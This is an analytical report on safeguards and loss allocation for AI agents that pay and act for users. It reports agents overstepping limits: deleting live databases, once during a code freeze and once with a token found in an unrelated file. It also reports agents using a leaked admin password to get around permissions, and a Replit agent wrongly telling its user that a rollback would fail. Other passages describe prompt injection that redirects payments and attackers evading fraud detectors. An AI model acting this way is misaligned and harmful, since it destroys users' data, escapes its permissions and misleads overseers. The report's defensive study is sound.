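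The Reserve Bank of India is increasing banks' responsibility while giving customers more controls. In June, it issued rules limiting customers' liability for electronic fraud, according to its *RBI Issues Amendment Directions* (2026). The November draft would also widen the definition of a bank's negligence from January 1, 2027. Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026) argues that banks must still prevent fraud and compensate victims, however many controls customers get.

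Card networks have focused on identifying agents and recording what users allowed. This gives banks better evidence, but it doesn't determine who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing.

Clear commitments from agent developers to cover losses are hard to find, as are detailed proposals from consumer groups. Bramwell's *Can You Get Your Money Back* (2026) warns consumers that their legal protection is unclear. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* observes that an agent adds a fourth party to the usual customer, payment firm and merchant. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* describes the danger that each company's contract will make somebody else liable.

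Making the user pay for every loss is a poor control, because a user can set a cap or choose a different agent but can't fix a model that follows instructions in hidden text or close a criminal's bank account. If the user's bank has to pay for every loss instead, its safest choice is to block agents altogether, since it may see only what the agent spent and not what the user asked for.

The New York attorney's proposal seems right for agents that exceed clear limits, because the provider can test the agent and restrict what it does. It also puts pressure on the provider, which may currently pay nothing, and in Britain the refund rule seems to have had the most effect on firms that had been paying the least. But a small developer might not have the money to cover large losses, so it would need insurance or a larger partner. Users should still bear some of the cost if they ignore a warning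 or set a cap far higher than the task needs, such as $5,000 for an agent that buys printer ink.

### Records that would settle a dispute

Sharing losses this way requires evidence of what went wrong. For each kind of dispute, the table lists the most useful record and the party that could probably have prevented the loss most easily.

| What happened | Most useful record | Who could have prevented it |
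|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent's token | Which software and key made the request | Whoever stored the token |
| The agent exceeded its limits | The user's original limits and the payment request | The agent's provider, or the firm enforcing the limits |
| Hidden text redirected the payment | What the agent read before paying, and where the account number came from | The agent's provider |
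| The money went to a criminal's account | Account-opening checks and earlier fraud reports | The receiving bank |
| The seller delivered nothing | The signed order and delivery records | The seller, or the firm that verified it |
| The user falsely disowned the purchase | What the approval screen showed, the user's response and proof of delivery | The user |

A signed mandate can supply the limits, but it doesn't show what the agent read or whether the hotel had a room. An action log written outside the model can record what the agent read. The provider shouldn't hold the only copy, because it may have to pay if the log shows a fault.

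Ashfords points out that a complete log may expose the user's spending habits, business relationships or financial trouble. A bank deciding who should pay for a Lisbon hotel needs the request, the pages the agent used to book it and the payment details, but not the rest of the user's email. The provider could keep the full log encrypted, give the bank a hash of it on the day of the payment, and release only the relevant part in a dispute. The bank could then use the hash to check that nobody had changed the log since.

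The log should also record when the user told each firm to stop the agent, and when that firm acted. If the user cancels a card token at 7:00 a.m. and the issuer approves another hotel charge at 7:30, the issuer should bear that loss, whatever the agent's original permission allowed.

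## What happens when attackers adapt to the controls?

An attacker can try again in a different way after one agent is stopped and one loss is settled. Most of the tests described so far used attacks written in advance, so they show how a control performs before attackers have had time to study it.

Attackers generally respond to a payment control by keeping each payment below the amount that triggers it, spreading the activity over several accounts or sellers, building a normal-looking history before stealing, or moving to a channel with weaker controls.

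### Staying small

If a bank asks for approval above $400, a thief who knows or guesses the limit can take $390, or take $390 five times. This may be happening in Britain, where losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% in 2025 while the number of cases rose by 11%. Which? suggests that criminals may be making smaller payments to avoid banks' defences.

Together, the two changes imply that the average loss per case fell by about 14%. But most of the extra cases involved stolen card details used online. If those cases usually involve smaller losses than other kinds, the average could have fallen without any criminal changing tactics. The case count can also overstate the number of victims, because UK Finance (2026) counts defrauded cards or accounts, so a person with three stolen cards can be counted three times.

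Splitting a theft into more payments gives the thief more chances to be caught. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) simulated thieves who planned either 20 payments of €2,500 from each victim or five of €15,000. One detector caught every thief who made many small payments, but only 36% of those who made a few large ones. Four of the six detectors did better against the small payments.

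### Spreading out

A count catches repeated payments only if it covers all of them. For *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (2017), Ali, Arief and colleagues used their own cards to test the payment pages of 389 popular websites. Nearly all the sites without extra bank checks limited how often someone could enter wrong card details, but they didn't share their counts, so an attacker who had a card number could work out the missing details by spreading guesses over many sites.

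Mastercard's network detected the guessing in fewer than ten attempts, even when they were spread across different sites. Visa's network didn't, and the attack recovered the details of every Visa card tested. The 47 sites that used 3-D Secure were safe because the issuer could see all the requests for a card.

The researchers warned 36 of the largest vulnerable sites. Four weeks later, eight had changed their checks. Two of the eight had only added one more detail for customers to enter, which gave attackers something else to guess.

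European rules have since made strong authentication normal for online card payments, so issuers should now see attempts on far more than the 12% of sites that used 3-D Secure in the study. A public account of what Visa changed is hard to find. Computer Weekly reports that online purchases with stolen card details still cost £423.5 million in Britain in 2025, up 3%. Criminals also get card details from phishing and data breaches, so this figure can't show whether guessing still works.

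A company with ten purchasing agents can easily repeat the websites' mistake. If each agent may pay a new seller three times before anyone reviews the seller, a fake shop can collect 30 payments before the first review.

### Building a history first

An anomaly score compares a payment with earlier ones, so an attacker who can add payments to the history can change the score. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulated this attack against detectors that banks retrain on recent payments. When a detector misses a fraudulent payment, that payment enters the training data as a legitimate one. The retrained detector is then slightly less likely to flag similar payments, so the thief can take a little more.

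The researchers added synthetic frauds to two sets of real bank payments and gave the thief 30 victims. When the thief had limited knowledge of the detector, the bank eventually caught between 55% and 91% of the attacks. But some attacks lasted a couple of months, and the average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342.

An attacker could do the same to an office agent by persuading it to order slightly more ink each month. A $40 order that grows by a quarter every month reaches about $580 after a year, though no order looks very different from the one before. A fixed cap of $60 an order would refuse the third order, but a cap that rises automatically after good behaviour would allow it, because the attacker can have the agent behave well enough to raise the cap.

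### Moving somewhere easier

In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) said that most fraud was now APP fraud and that banks' security measures had made account takeovers, in which a thief gets into the victim's account, negligible. The table shows how much digital payment fraud people reported to India's national cybercrime portal.

| Year | Frauds reported | Value (₹ billion) | Average loss (₹) |
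|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 260,000 | 5.5 | 21,000 |
| 2022 | 690,000 | 22.9 | 33,000 |
| 2023 | 1.31 million | 74.7 | 57,000 |
| 2024 | 2.4 million | 228.5 | 95,000 |
| 2025 | 2.8 million | 229.3 | 82,000 |

These figures suggest that criminals who could no longer break into accounts began deceiving the owners instead, but they don't prove it. The series doesn't separate takeovers from APP fraud, and the RBI gives no earlier figure for takeovers, so we can't tell how much takeover fraud there was to begin with. Digital payments also grew quickly, and people may have become more willing to report fraud. Fake call centres and deepfake impersonation could have spread even if accounts had remained easy to break into.

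A second Indian series moved in the opposite direction. Frauds involving cards, internet banking and digital payments in the RBI's bank fraud data fell from 28,836 in the 2023–24 financial year to 293 in 2025–26, according to BasisPoint Insight's *Large-Ticket Frauds Drive Sharp Rise in Bank Fraud Value Despite Fewer Cases*. The drop could reflect fewer break-ins or a change in what banks report. The portal received 2.8 million complaints in 2025, so the two series clearly measure different things.

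In Britain, unauthorised fraud fell to £703.4 million in 2025 while APP fraud rose by 19% to £576.4 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). The fall was about £37 million and the rise about £92 million, so even if criminals had made up the whole fall through APP fraud, that would explain less than half the rise. Investment fraud alone accounts for roughly two-thirds of the rise. These totals are compatible with Frontier's finding that APP fraud fell after the refund rule, because Frontier compared different periods, covered only Faster Payments and left out scams that victims reported late.

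An attacker needs much less effort to move an agent to a weaker payment channel than to move a person. A scammer who wants a person to pay in stablecoin may have to talk them through opening a wallet. An agent that already has both a card and a wallet only needs a reason to choose the wallet, such as a discount. The available payment systems also vary in maturity. In early 2026, Mao and colleagues found that OKX, a cryptocurrency company, still described the dispute process for its newly announced payment protocol as forthcoming. A user can prevent the switch to a wallet by giving the agent only a card.

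### How much does the attacker need to know?

Carminati and colleagues gave their simulated thieves four levels of knowledge. Each thief trained its own copy of a fraud detector, tested possible payments on it, and sent only those the copy accepted. The least informed thieves had an old set of payments and no knowledge of the bank's system. Even so, 54% to 100% of the payments they sent got past the bank's detector, depending on the detector and the size of the payments.

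Partial knowledge of the bank's system, or access to its training data, made little consistent difference. Thieves with complete knowledge of the system avoided detection entirely. Every thief needed to see a month of the victim's payments and be able to pay from the account. Someone who steals a card can usually do neither, but an attacker who hijacks an agent with access to its user's bank account may be able to do both.

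These rates may overstate how often the attacks would succeed against a real bank. The researchers used real customers' payments but synthetic frauds. Only 13.6% of the attacks in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2021) succeeded against a production system, even though the attacker had the training data. That paper used different attacks and data, so the gap is only a rough sign that laboratory rates may be too high.

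An attacker can also learn from accepted and declined payments alone. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025), in *FRAUD-RLA*, built a program that picks the details of a card payment and adjusts its next choice based on whether the bank accepts the payment. The table shows the share of its frauds that succeeded against two detectors on synthetic card payments. One detector was a neural network and the other was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

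| What the attacker can't see | Detector | First 300 frauds | First 4,000 frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random forest | 15% | 75% |
| Nothing | Neural network | 72% | 89% |
| Card's and seller's payment history | Random forest | 24% | 28% |
| Card's and seller's payment history | Neural network | 80% | 97% |

The two detectors caught ordinary fraud about equally well, so a bank that tested only for that would have had no reason to prefer the random forest. Payment history made the random forest much harder to evade, presumably because the attacker couldn't see or change it. The protection was weaker on real card payments from 2013, where 64% of the first 4,000 frauds got past the random forest even with half the details hidden from the attacker and another quarter fixed. About half the payments in these tests were fraudulent, so the results can't show how many honest payments the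 detectors would flag in normal use.

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also found that the attacker's control over the data matters. The benchmark attacked neural-network detectors with full knowledge of how they worked. On online card payments, the attack changed an average of 94 decisions while keeping the records valid, but only four when it could alter only details that a real fraudster controls. The same restriction didn't help on loan applications, where the attack still changed about 2,800 decisions. Much of a loan decision depends on what the borrower writes, such as their income, while the useful card data mostly came from records the attacker couldn't edit.

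For agents, this favours evidence such as the age of the payee's account or a quote the seller has signed. An agent's stated reasons are much easier to manipulate. They helped detectors in Agentic Commerce Bench catch agents planning to evade a control, but an attacker who knows that a bank reads them can try to make the agent give ordinary-sounding reasons.

The best defence in Zeng and colleagues' tests was adversarial training, which means training the detector on simulated attacks with the correct labels. They scored each detector on how well it ranked bad cases above good ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The attack cut the loan detector's score from 0.31 to 0.11, and adversarial training raised it to 0.32. Adversarial training also helped on two sets of card payments, but less. A simpler defence, trimming extreme values before they reach the detector, gave no reliable benefit.

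### What AI changes

A criminal doesn't need a powerful AI model to probe a fraud detector, since the program in *FRAUD-RLA* used a very small neural network. Agents matter more because they reduce the effort each attempt takes and provide many similar targets.

Suppose a deception works once in 1,000 tries. A phone scammer who makes 20 calls a day would succeed about once every 50 days. A program that sends 1,000 messages an hour to shopping agents would succeed about once an hour, and could reuse the wording that worked. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), an attacker targeting an AI model that sorts security alerts succeeded 22% of the time at first and 56% within eight attempts.

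A bank may not see an attacker's repeated attempts, even though they should be easy to notice. If an agent resists a malicious message, it makes no payment, so only the agent's provider has a record of the attempt. An attacker may also be able to practise on their own copy of the agent, where failed attempts look like ordinary use.

Malicious text that works on an agent is more valuable to an attacker when many people use that agent. Suppose 10,000 users' agents, each with a $400 cap, visit a page containing text that works 5% of the time. The attacker gets $200,000 from 500 users, even though no agent exceeds its cap.

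Some evidence suggests that attacks don't spread easily between models. When Uchibeke replayed full conversations from the APort Vault contest, only 73 of 2,809 attacks caused a forbidden payment on any model. Of those, 33 worked on one model, 28 on two, and 12 on three to five. Using several models should therefore limit the reach of one attack. But the contestants were trying to beat one agent, and the test didn't measure how reliably an attack works when repeated on the same model, which is what matters for the 10,000 users.

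The models behaved much more alike when the payee was approved. At the fourth level, 809 of 1,293 messages got all 14 models to request a payment to the approved payee. Their instructions allowed such payments, so these weren't necessarily failures. But an attacker who gets onto an allowlist could expect many different agents to pay.

### When the attacker knows the rules

An attacker who learns that an agent's spending limit is $500 a day will take $500 a day and can't take more. But knowing how a detector works can let the attacker avoid it altogether.

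Suppose an attacker hijacks 100 agents, each with a $500 daily cap, and a detector stops 70% of them before any money moves. The attacker gets $15,000. If the attacker adapts and the detection rate falls to 35%, the loss rises to $32,500, and if the detector fails completely, it rises to $50,000. With no cap and no working detector, the loss could reach $6 million in ten minutes if each agent made five $20 payments a second, as in the earlier example.

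This applies only to limits that refuse a payment, and not to approval thresholds, which an attacker can stay below.

Allowlists also work when attackers know about them, though attackers may then target the person who maintains the list.

Detectors remain useful within these limits even when attackers partly evade them, because a detector can reduce a theft without ever flagging it. In Carminati and colleagues' study, thieves without complete knowledge dropped many planned payments because their own copies of a detector rejected them. The least informed group sent only about 50% to 71% of its planned payments.

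### Sharing data

Mastercard's result in the Newcastle study suggests that sharing data between firms is the most direct answer to attackers who spread their activity across firms. In April, the RBI was working on a prototype platform that would give the paying bank a risk score for the payee before each payment. A commentary published by UK Finance also calls for banks to pool their analysis. Neither source gives results.

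Shared fraud data can't protect a scam's first victim, and it may arrive too late for many others if victims take days to report the scam. Sharing also makes mistakes more damaging, because a seller that one bank wrongly marks as a fraudster could lose customers at every bank that uses the data. For agents, the sharing should include agent providers as well as banks, since providers can see failed attempts to manipulate the agents.

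### Adding chance

Randomising a detector makes it harder for attackers to learn from its outputs. *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) argues that this increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. That is less of an obstacle when each attempt takes little time or money, because a program can repeat the same test until the more common output is clear.

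Random human review is harder for attackers to learn to avoid. Suppose a bank holds 2% of payments for review, chosen at random, and the reviewer always recognises fraud. A thief has a 2% chance of being caught if they take the money in one large payment, a 40% chance if they split it into 25 payments, and an 87% chance if they split it into 100. A thief who knows the 2% rate can reduce the risk only by making fewer, larger payments, which a cap on payment size can block.

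Reviewing 2% of payments at $1 a review adds an average of two cents to each payment. Two cents is negligible for a hotel booking but about three times the median payment in Agentic Commerce Bench. For tiny payments, the bank could instead review a random sample of agents each day.

### Retraining without learning the wrong lesson

Retraining lets a detector catch up with new tactics. In *FraudFox*, Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026) report significant gains from a system at Amazon that adjusts how it combines several risk scores as attackers change their behaviour. The system also accounts for how many orders people have time to investigate.

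A bank risks training its detector on frauds that the detector misclassified as honest payments. The bank could wait to train on payments until customers have had time to report fraud. But waiting three months would leave the detector three months behind the attackers, so the bank has to choose between fast updates and reliable labels.

Adversarial training avoids some of this delay because the bank creates the attacks itself. Paladini and colleagues generated artificial frauds from honest payments and added those that fooled the detector to its training data, labelled as fraud. When the attacker had limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the theft completely, and in the worse cases cut the average amount stolen by 32% to 96%. One kind of detector improved less and sometimes got worse.

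The defence produced between 13% and 83% more false positives. The earlier detector flagged about 14 honest payments for each fraud. With the same increase, it would flag between 16 and 26, assuming it caught the same number of ordinary frauds. The higher figure is above the 20 or so that the Pix estimate would justify, although the defence might still be worthwhile during an active attack.

### Limits tied to the user

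A single budget for all of a user's agents and payment methods still limits the loss when an attacker spreads payments over many sellers. A per-user limit is safer than a per-payee limit because a criminal can open another shop or recruit another account holder but can't create more money in the user's account.

A limit on each user can't stop an attacker from taking $400 from each of 500 people. The agents' provider and the receiving bank are best placed to notice that hundreds of agents are suddenly paying the same new account. If the attacker uses 500 different accounts, the provider may have to look instead for the page that all the agents read.

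Capping how much money an account can receive would make the theft harder to scale. The RBI's April paper suggested an annual cap of ₹2.5 million for accounts that hadn't passed an extra review, though its November draft left this out. Under that cap, a criminal would need at least 400 such accounts to collect ₹1 billion in a year.

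## Do the controls work for actions that move no money?

A spending cap works even on an attacker who knows about it, because every payment has an amount that counts toward the cap. Agents also send messages, delete files, change software and share data, and these actions have no such amount.

### What payments have that other actions lack

A spending cap can limit purchases as different as a hotel room and an ink cartridge because both have a price. Payments also leave a record in a ledger, and stolen money is missing from the user's balance. But when an agent leaks a customer list, the original is still on the company's server, so the company may not find out for months.

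Money can leave an account by only a few routes, and most of them pass through a firm that can refuse the payment. A bank transfer or card payment also needs a receiving account, which somebody had to open under a name. But an agent with internet access can send data in an email, a web form, a comment on a public website or even the web address of a page it opens. Banks can sometimes get money back, but the sender of an email can't stop the recipient from keeping a copy.

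### Ten payments and one email

Limiting an agent to ten payments of $50 caps the loss at $500, but limiting it to ten emails doesn't cap the harm in the same way. Suppose a company has 100,000 customers and stores about 50 bytes on each, enough for a name and an email address. The whole list takes up 5 MB and fits in one attachment, so an agent allowed to send only one email a year could still disclose all of it.

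Counting customer records is better than counting emails. An agent limited to 20 records a day can disclose at most 20 a day. But records aren't equally sensitive, and disclosing one that contains an administrator's password could do more harm than disclosing thousands of phone numbers.

The closest equivalent of a spending cap is a limit on what the agent can read, because an agent can't disclose data it has never had access to. If a customer-service agent can open only the record of the customer it is talking to, each conversation can expose only that customer's data, however many messages the agent sends.

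The table lists counterparts of the payment controls.

| Control | What it counts or checks | Where it acts | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly limit | Messages sent, or files and records deleted | Mail server, file system or database | One message or file may be the one that matters |
| Hold on mail to new recipients | Whether the account has written to this address before | Mail server | Sensitive data sent to a familiar address |
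| Delayed deletion | Time since the request | Storage service | Losses that nobody notices in time |
| Allowlist of destinations | The address that would receive the data | Mail server or network gateway | Disclosure through an approved destination |
| Approval for irreversible changes | Whether the change is of a listed type | Program that runs the agent's commands | Changes missing from the list, and careless approvals |
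| Gradual software release | Users who receive the new version | Release system | Harm to the first users and to any data they share with others |

### Counting files, not commands

Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a limit of 100 deletions an hour would have stopped it in about a fifth of a second and saved the other 47,900 files.

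The limit has to count files, because one command can delete any number of them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that first runs an agent's commands on a temporary copy of its files. If a clean-up command deletes more than a set number of files in the copy, the system discards the copy and leaves the real files alone.

Such a threshold can also interfere with legitimate work. For example, coding agents may delete thousands of files at once when they clear out downloaded software packages before reinstalling them. The threshold could exempt folders whose contents the agent can rebuild.

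SC Media UK reported that an AI coding agent deleted 48,000 files because of mishandled Windows junctions, which are folders that redirect to another place on the disk. A rule that confines an agent to one folder therefore has to check where each path really leads, just as a payee allowlist has to check the account number as well as the name.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent when the agent deleted the app's live database. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion happened during a freeze meant to prevent any changes to live systems. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. Afterwards, the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but it worked, and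 he recovered the data.

The app used the same database for testing and for live data. If the agent's login had worked only on a separate test database, the agent couldn't have touched the live data. Replit introduced this separation after the incident. An approval step enforced outside the agent would have acted later, when the agent tried to run the destructive commands. A limit on the number of commands would probably have made no difference, since one command can empty a table.

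Some experimental evidence supports blaming the shared database. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and tested agents based on five current models. In their version of the Replit incident, the agent had to fix a bug in software whose tests used the live database. The agents wiped live records in about half of the sessions. In a matched version whose tests used a temporary database, the records survived in all 15 sessions. The real agent reportedly ran destructive commands after seeing empty query results, so the rebuild may not match exactly what went wrong.

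Across 108 such replications, the models made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% when the researchers removed the suspected cause. These rates don't apply to everyday work, because every replication started from a known failure. Of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker, so a defence that only looks for malicious instructions would have caught none of them.

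The second database belonged to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, its coding agent ran into a login problem while working on a test system. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (2026) reports that a single request deleted the volume and the backups stored on it, with no confirmation step.

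A limit of one deletion an hour would have allowed that request, but a token that worked only on the test system would have blocked it. The actual token gave access to everything in the account, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company, Railway. Railway recovered the data and keeps separate disaster backups at another site.

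### Deleting later

Railway already had a control that would have helped. When a customer deleted a volume from the website's dashboard, Railway kept it for 48 hours in case they changed their mind, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Less than two weeks before PocketOS's loss became public, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on April 13. In Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

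Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced the same 48-hour delay for software requests. Without that delay, Railway resembled a bank that holds large transfers made in its app but not those made through another channel. An agent is more likely than a person to use the unprotected route because it normally works through software requests.

Delays work better for deletions than for most payments. A reviewer has to recognise a bad payment from its details to stop it, but anyone can tell that a live database has gone when the website stops working. Delays are less effective at protecting data that nobody uses every day.

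In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small AI models database tasks that contained hazards, such as an ambiguous request to clean up. In 215 of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders table. A company might not notice the loss for months.

The database's default settings also affected how often agents permanently destroyed protected records. This happened in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, but in none of 432 on Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MySQL, because the test setup stopped its change log from covering the original data.

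The researchers, who develop a database tool, also used a script to run a set of typical mistakes on four databases with the vendors' recommended backups. The backups restored all the protected records that were lost. On MySQL and MariaDB, however, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restore. Anyone recovering from an agent's mistake therefore needs to check who has access as well as what data is missing.

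Restoring data can also erase legitimate changes. Replit now keeps a continuous history of each live database, for seven days by default, and a restore replaces the current data with the data from a chosen moment. If an agent deletes customer records at 2 a.m. and somebody restores the 1:59 a.m. version at 10 a.m., the restore also erases eight hours of new orders unless somebody copies them first. Users can shorten the history or turn it off, so an agent shouldn't have access to that setting.

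### Permissions don't limit size

An agent's permissions work much like an allowlist. Kaya and colleagues tested logins that could change or delete individual records but, on most of the databases, couldn't remove or empty whole tables. These restrictions eliminated the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka. They made almost no difference on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, because the agents could still delete records one by one or in bulk. Between a third and a little over half of the remaining loss came from agents following a deletion instruction hidden in the data.

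Permission to delete records has to come with a limit on how many, just as a payment allowlist needs a spending cap. The database or a program in front of it has to enforce that limit.

Some agents also tried to get around the restriction. The researchers had left an administrator's password in one of the tables, and agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly to make a change that their own login didn't allow. Twenty of those 24 trials involved one model, Qwen3.5-9B, which saw the password in 70 trials.

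Permissions work better when they cover the details of an action. Limiting who an agent can email, for example, lets it handle correspondence without letting it email an attacker. *Progent* (2025) tested rules of this kind and found that they cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% without making the agent less useful. Allowing or blocking whole tools gave worse results for both safety and usefulness.

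Someone still has to write the rules, and *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this problem as unsolved. For a payment, "up to $400, hotels only" covers most of what matters. But a user who asks an agent to fix a slow website may not know which files the agent needs to change.

### Holding messages in an outbox

A mail server can hold an agent's first message to a new address until the user approves it. This would stop many attempts to send data to a stranger, but it doesn't help when the agent sends the wrong data to a familiar address.

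Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a system failure. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, and prepares a message for the company's internal chat channel. Each step is routine, but the summary may reveal the key to people who shouldn't have it. A filter that searches for the exact key could miss a reworded or encoded version. This problem doesn't arise with money, because passing $50 through three accounts doesn't change the amount.

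The Cordon system holds outgoing messages in an outbox and changes files only in a temporary copy. It also records which results the agent derived from which sources. When the task is finished, it checks everything together, then either releases the messages and saves the file changes or discards them all.

In tests on 45 workflows that led to a harmful action, Cordon stopped all 45 in time, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. But Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around harms that become visible only across several steps, which is what Cordon checks for, so its advantage might be smaller elsewhere. *SABER* (2026) suggests that such harms are common, at least in its own tests of coding agents, where an average of 21% of runs caused harm through a series of actions that each looked plausible.

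Cordon did little to disrupt ordinary work. Agents using it completed 90% of tasks on one standard benchmark, compared with 87.5% without it, and 100% either way on another. When users approved every risky action in the 45 workflows, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

An outbox is less suitable when the agent needs an answer before it can continue. If the agent has to ask a supplier for a price and then place an order, the first email must go out before anybody can check the whole task. Cordon can't recall that email or undo changes made through tools it doesn't monitor.

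### Doing the right thing twice

The agent in Lisbon booked three hotels because the first site never confirmed the booking. The same can happen with any action on another company's system. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks such as renewing a subscription or changing a database, and sometimes removed the confirmation after the action had succeeded.

The agents completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions, but when a confirmation was missing on those same tasks, they recovered properly only 46.7% of the time. Agents that simply tried again repeated the action in 53% of trials.

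The main tests used two small models, but larger commercial ones showed the same gap. The remedy, as in payment systems, is a unique identifier that lets the receiving system recognise a repeated request. Three of the 12 test tasks, two for payments and one for messages, involved systems that supported this, and agents using identifiers recovered every time on all three. Adding an identifier didn't help where the receiving system had no such protection. The harm from a repeated request depends on the action, since deleting the same file twice does no extra harm but a second copy of a cancellation notice may make a customer worry about other errors.

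### Changing software in stages

A company can limit the harm from a faulty software change by releasing it to a small share of users first. If it has 100,000 users and releases the change to 1% of them, a fault affects 1,000 people at first. This is similar to making a small first payment to an unknown seller, and it fails in a similar way if the fault appears only after everyone has the new version. It also fails if the new version damages a database that all users share. Limiting the number of changed lines is a poor alternative, because one line can switch off a password check.

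Common tools may not fully undo a software change. Chen and colleagues compared Cordon's rollback with Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code. After an agent's failed step, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to continue in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command never did, because it left behind new files that Git wasn't tracking. A more thorough clean-up worked in 12 trials but didn't restore changed file permissions.

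### Which changes need approval?

A bank can ask for approval of every payment above $400. For actions that move no money, somebody has to define what counts as irreversible. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) shows how much detail this takes. Its rule on permanent deletion covers emptying a file, while a separate rule covers replacing the file's contents, even though both actions lose the old contents if there is no earlier copy.

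The rule also ignores a deletion command that an agent only writes into a script. This avoids many pointless requests, but the system then has to make one when something runs the script.

Wang and colleagues tested defences taken from the incident reports. The models caused no harm when the user had to confirm the action, or when software tracked where data came from and where it was going. Checks that only matched the wording of an action let some rephrased attacks through. Real users may be less careful than Wang and colleagues assumed, since Yan's participants often approved things they hadn't asked for.

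A specific warning can reduce harm before anyone has to approve an action. Wang and colleagues added a note to the agent's tool results that named the hazard and its consequence, such as tests that would erase the live database. Harm fell for all five models, and to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, harm stayed between 83% and 98%. But someone has to know about the hazard to write the warning, and once they do, it is usually safer to give the tests their own database.
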